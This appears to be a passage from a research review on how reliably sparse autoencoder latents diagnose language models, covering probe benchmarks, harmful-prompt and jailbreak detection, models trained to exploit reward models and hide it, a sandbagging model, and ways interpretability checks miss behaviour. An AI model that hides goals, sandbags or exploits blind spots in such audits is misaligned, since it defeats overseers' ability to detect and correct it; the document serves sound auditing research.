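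The activations came from the last token of each text, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The competing methods were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

Someone who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score will make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by simulating a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They compared a researcher who could choose an SAE probe with one who couldn't.

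With plenty of balanced data, the first researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average score was slightly worse. The SAE probes also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples, or when the share of positive examples varied from 5% to 95%. They didn't beat logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong.

On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An auditor who knew only the latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", could easily conclude wrongly that a French text mentioned none.

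An earlier Anthropic study, which used each latent's highest value anywhere in a text, had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens too, so over half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

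Better SAEs might still produce better results, though Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. A contributor to the discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects to using one layer for every task. If the model represents a concept with a few features at some other layer, the wrong choice of layer will hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than one that can use the whole activation.

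### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to what a safety auditor would need: detecting when a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary probes. Rajamanoharan and another member of the team, Neel Nanda, had also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

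The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Other prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting the words in the text. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words. The team tested generalisation on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests of kinds absent from the training data.

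An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the model's activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. So the part of the activation that the SAE discarded mattered much more on the new prompts, which are the kind an auditor is likely to worry about.

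Smith and colleagues considered two explanations for why the latents performed poorly. The SAE may have failed to learn a feature for harmful intent, or the model may have no such feature and instead represent many simpler ones that a linear probe can combine. In the second case, the SAE could be accurate and still be the wrong tool for this task.

Sam Marks, who has worked on audits of models with hidden goals, objected that the test didn't show much about SAEs in particular, because even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still suggested that the SAE had missed the right concepts. This researcher's wider pessimism also came from other failed applications and from known faults such as absorption.

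Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to Marks's proposal, but with a language model instead of a person. They had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on altered test examples by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC from altering the examples, mainly because latents such as the one for "living room" were relevant but didn't generalise.

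Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. After these results, the DeepMind team gave less priority to improving SAEs but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. It planned to study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models.

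### Detection and discovery

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the negative results concern concepts the researcher has already named. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. With labelled examples, an ordinary probe can use that information directly. The paper cites a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, in which four other methods beat an SAE at detection. One of them simply asked a language model whether the concept was present.

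But a researcher can't train a probe for a concept she hasn't thought of. If she wants to know what makes people click on a news headline, an SAE can give her thousands of candidate concepts, and she can check which predict clicks. Even if the answer is a familiar concept like surprise, Peng, Movva and colleagues call this discovery, because she didn't know the answer beforehand. They say that work on what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem succeeded for the same reason.

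Researchers who reported negative results with SAEs also made useful discoveries with them. A DeepMind team found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe could have appeared to detect harm by learning to detect questions, so the team removed such differences from the data.

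Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. One latent had an AUC of 0.82, yet it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led them to count the texts' final characters, a check that doesn't rely on the SAE, and they found that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

Both groups later pointed out that simpler methods can find the same cues. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe for the ChatGPT task on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE still has some practical advantages, since it can separate cues that a single probe combines, and many latents already have published labels.

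In one dataset, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences was more accurate than an ordinary probe. According to a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than the probe did.

The argument for using SAEs for discovery is convincing but limited. Discovery needs baselines too, because clustering the texts, searching them or reading a sample might produce the same leads with less effort. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, the researcher can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe, so the SAE's weakness at detection matters less. But a researcher who finds some unknown concepts with an SAE still knows little about how many others it missed.

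Marks sees most of the value in a situation between the two, where the researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolate it. For example, she may want to separate what a model believes from what it expects a person to believe, but have no examples where those beliefs differ. He cites an earlier study in which he and colleagues removed gender cues from a profession classifier by deleting latents, without data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed, but Marks thinks the general argument still holds. Another commenter doubted that the situation would often arise, because anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could use that effort to create the missing data.

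### Hidden objectives with a known answer

Researchers can create a known answer for an audit by training a hidden goal into a model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated such a model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri and colleagues released a copy of the model so that others could test their own auditing methods.

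The original exercise tested SAEs on a realistic task. But Marks, one of its organisers, later reported that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline. He concluded that auditors can learn more from training data without looking inside the model than he had realised. So an auditor who finds a planted goal with an SAE may not have needed the SAE.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compared SAE methods on planted goals. They first trained a shared sparse dictionary on four open models. To examine a fifth model, they fitted a linear decoder D that reproduced as much as possible of its activation h from the shared latents z, and trained a second SAE on the remainder:

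r = h − Dz.

They planted three goals in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The SAE trained on the remainder ranked the planted mechanism first in all six reported runs. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models. Neither ranked the planted mechanism first, so an auditor working down either list would have had to examine something irrelevant before reaching it.

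The method probably works because comparing the model with others removes much of what any language model represents. But the comparison could also hide a problem that all the models share. If the four reference models had learned to flatter users, the shared dictionary could represent flattery, and the remainder from the fifth model might contain little trace of it. Wu and Che planted narrow, unusual goals by making small changes to the weights. A goal that develops during ordinary training might be harder to isolate.

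### SAE latents in system cards

Developers have begun to use SAEs when assessing their own models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, Anthropic lists SAE latents among several interpretability methods it tried using to investigate the model's behaviour.

Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, describes two difficulties with using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to diagnose a model. An SAE produces a separate set of values for every token, so even a short transcript can contain thousands to millions of activations to interpret. Many latents also concern syntax or particular words and have no bearing on safety. For Opus 4.6, the researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. They say such workarounds have had varying success.

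*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, describes how Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses SAEs. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents most influenced the model's behaviour. These included latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

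Gradients help with the first difficulty because they reduce millions of activations to a short list. They also provide some evidence that a latent affects the output. They don't show whether its label is right, or how often the latent fails to fire when the model does what the label describes. If a latent labeled "strategic manipulation" fires on a suspicious transcript, that is a good reason to examine it more closely, but a low value on other transcripts is a much weaker reason to trust them.

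### The same meaning in other words

An auditor also needs to know whether a latent still fires when the same meaning is worded differently. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, the number of latents the SAE keeps.

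For rare latents, the average rate was 64.5% with k = 32, 59.1% with k = 64 and 49.7% with k = 128. Dictionary size had little effect. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have selected the SAEs with the least reliable rare latents. The most common latents were much more stable, with rates above 95% as the researchers increased dictionary size and k together.

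A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, which explains much of this. If k = 2 and three latents score 5.00, 3.02 and 3.01, the SAE keeps the first two. If a paraphrase raises the third score to 3.03 and leaves the others unchanged, the second latent switches off, although the evidence for it is just as strong. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff switched off after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. An auditor can check how far a latent is above the cutoff before relying on it.

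These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that latents were more sensitive at a higher L0. The difference may come from the choice of texts. Tian and colleagues mostly started from texts that activated a latent strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation. A higher k lets in more weak activations, which a small change in wording can remove.

The rates somewhat overstate the problem, because some latents represent a word and not its meaning, and these should switch off after a paraphrase. But the latents that Huang and colleagues call rare fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, and the averages leave out anything rarer. A typical latent is much rarer than that, so this test provides little evidence about the latents that might matter most in a search for misconduct. Huang and colleagues also changed the training loss to keep active latents above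 their closest competitors after a paraphrase. This raised the rate for rare latents by about nine percentage points on new texts, but many failures remained.

### A compressed copy of the model

An auditor may examine a slightly different model from the one people use, because developers often quantize models, rounding their weights to fewer bits to save memory. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether an SAE trained on the original model still works on a quantized copy.

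Duan ran both versions on the same text, passed their activations through the same SAE, and calculated the correlation between each latent's values before and after rounding. A latent survived if the correlation was above 0.9. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, along with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived |
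|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Compressed to 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original, but nearly a fifth of the SAE's latents no longer passed the test. At 6 bits, almost half the latents failed, even though perplexity rose by only 4%. By a second measure of perplexity, the 6-bit model also did better than the original. A developer who checks only how well the compressed model predicts text could wrongly assume that the SAE works as before.

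Most of the affected latents had changed only moderately. At 6 bits, none had a correlation below 0.5, and a latent with a correlation of 0.85 could still be useful as a lead. Latents with low peak values were the most fragile. Only 5% of the quarter with the lowest peaks survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

Duan used the simplest rounding method, and more careful ones may do less damage. The study also left out latents that fire on fewer than one token in a thousand. Still, evaluators should repeat any important test on the copy that will be deployed, and do the same if training continues after the SAE is finished. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the SAE for Claude Mythos Preview came from a snapshot taken during the later stages of training.

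### Editing a latent without other changes

To test whether a latent contributes to some behaviour, an auditor can change its value and watch what the model does. If she simply replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, she changes two things at once, because the reconstruction also lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the missing part back. If z holds the original latent values and z′ the edited ones, the new activation is

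x′ = (Dz′ + b) + (x − Dz − b) = x + D(z′ − z).

In the invented example from the first section, the activation was (3.4, 3.7, 6) and the SAE reconstructed it as (3, 4, 6), with latent 4 contributing (3, 4, 0). Deleting latent 4 from the reconstruction gives (0, 0, 6). Adding back the reconstruction error, (0.4, −0.3, 0), gives (0.4, −0.3, 6), which differs from the original activation only by latent 4's contribution. The advantage of keeping the error is clearest when the auditor edits nothing, because the result is then the original activation, while the plain reconstruction is still (3, 4, 6) and may change the model's behaviour.

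Even a clean edit needs a comparison with other edits of the same size. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was instructed to sandbag, which means to perform worse than it can. Increasing latents related to sandbagging, deception or awareness of being tested recovered up to about 25% of the model's hidden ability. But increasing unrelated latents did only slightly worse, and the results were mixed, so the recovery is weak evidence that the related latents represent the decision to sandbag. Earlier work had also shown that adding random noise can make a sandbagging model perform better. Most of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any way.

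### What a reliable diagnosis needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues set out how strong different kinds of evidence are for four claims about a latent. In simplified form:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent fits its description | A label based only on selected texts that activate it | The label predicts firing on new texts, both positive and negative | The label also passes difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
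| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good results on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Good results on other kinds of data, calibrated predictions, equal access to labels for every method, and checks for misleading cues |
| The model uses the latent in a computation | Latents that fire together, or edits without controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests that change the meaning of the input, control for reconstruction error and examine other routes through the model |
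| The latent can control behaviour | A few chosen successes | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

A diagnosis usually combines the first two claims, and often the third. The "living room" latent had excellent results on new English examples but failed on another kind of data, so someone who stopped at moderate evidence would have trusted it too much.

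The failures described so far suggest eight requirements for anyone who wants to rely on a diagnosis:

1. State the claim before looking for latents, and say which model and which kind of input it covers. "This model recommends a certain brand when people ask for recipes" can turn out to be false. "This model has a feature related to persuasion" is so vague that some latent will almost certainly fit it. Duan's results are a reason to name the exact version of the model as well.
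2. Collect labelled cases with and without the property, in several languages and wordings, and include near misses. The DeepMind team's requests to count the words in harmful text are good examples of near misses. Prompts should vary too. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on sentiment in Gemma-2-2B where a method improved F1 by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.
3. Report misses and false alarms separately, at the frequency expected in use. A balanced test can make a label for a rare latent look far more precise than it is.
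4. Compare the SAE with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, and with methods that don't look inside the model. Otherwise the SAE may get credit for an easy task, as happened with the planted goal that semantic search could help to find.
5. Run the same procedure with a randomized control. Some latents with random encoders also match concepts and get readable labels, so a convincing label isn't enough.
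6. Repeat the diagnosis with SAEs trained from other seeds. Since most of the latents in one pair of SAEs had no counterpart in the other, the auditor should check whether she reaches the same conclusion, even if she reaches it through different latents.
7. If the claim is about what causes a behaviour, edit the latents while keeping the reconstruction error, and make equally large edits to unrelated latents. The sandbagging experiment shows how misleading the result can be without them.
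8. State what the SAE covers. This includes the layer, the training text, the share of variance it leaves unexplained, and the latents that were too rare to test. The fall in the DeepMind probe's score on reconstructions shows that the unexplained part can contain the information an auditor needs.

Checking the third requirement can take a large number of prompts. Suppose a model behaves badly on one prompt in 10,000 and a latent fires on 80% of these. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, the latent can fire on no more than about 0.008% of the other prompts. If the true rate of false alarms is p, the chance of seeing none in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The auditor would therefore need to see no false alarms in about 37,500 harmless prompts to be reasonably confident that the rate is low enough.

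An auditor can meet the first seven requirements without a full list of the model's features. Some need labels for the property in question, but none needs labels for everything else the model represents. She can meet the last one only in part, because she can report what the SAE fails to reconstruct and which latents she could not test, but not which features are missing. So an SAE can help her confirm or reject a specific claim, but it can't show that a model has no hidden goal of any kind.

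Even for a specific goal, labelled cases may be hard to get. If the goal may never have occurred before, an auditor has no natural examples to test on, so she has to plant it in other models and assume that a natural one would look similar inside. A good detector would be worth this effort. If the latent in the opening example missed the goal in only 5% of models that have it, instead of 60%, its failure to activate would lower the probability that a model has the goal from 10% to about 0.6%. But to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, she would have to test the latent on at least 59 models with the goal without a miss. At the same confidence level, Wu and Che's six successes in six runs, even if they were independent, would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%.
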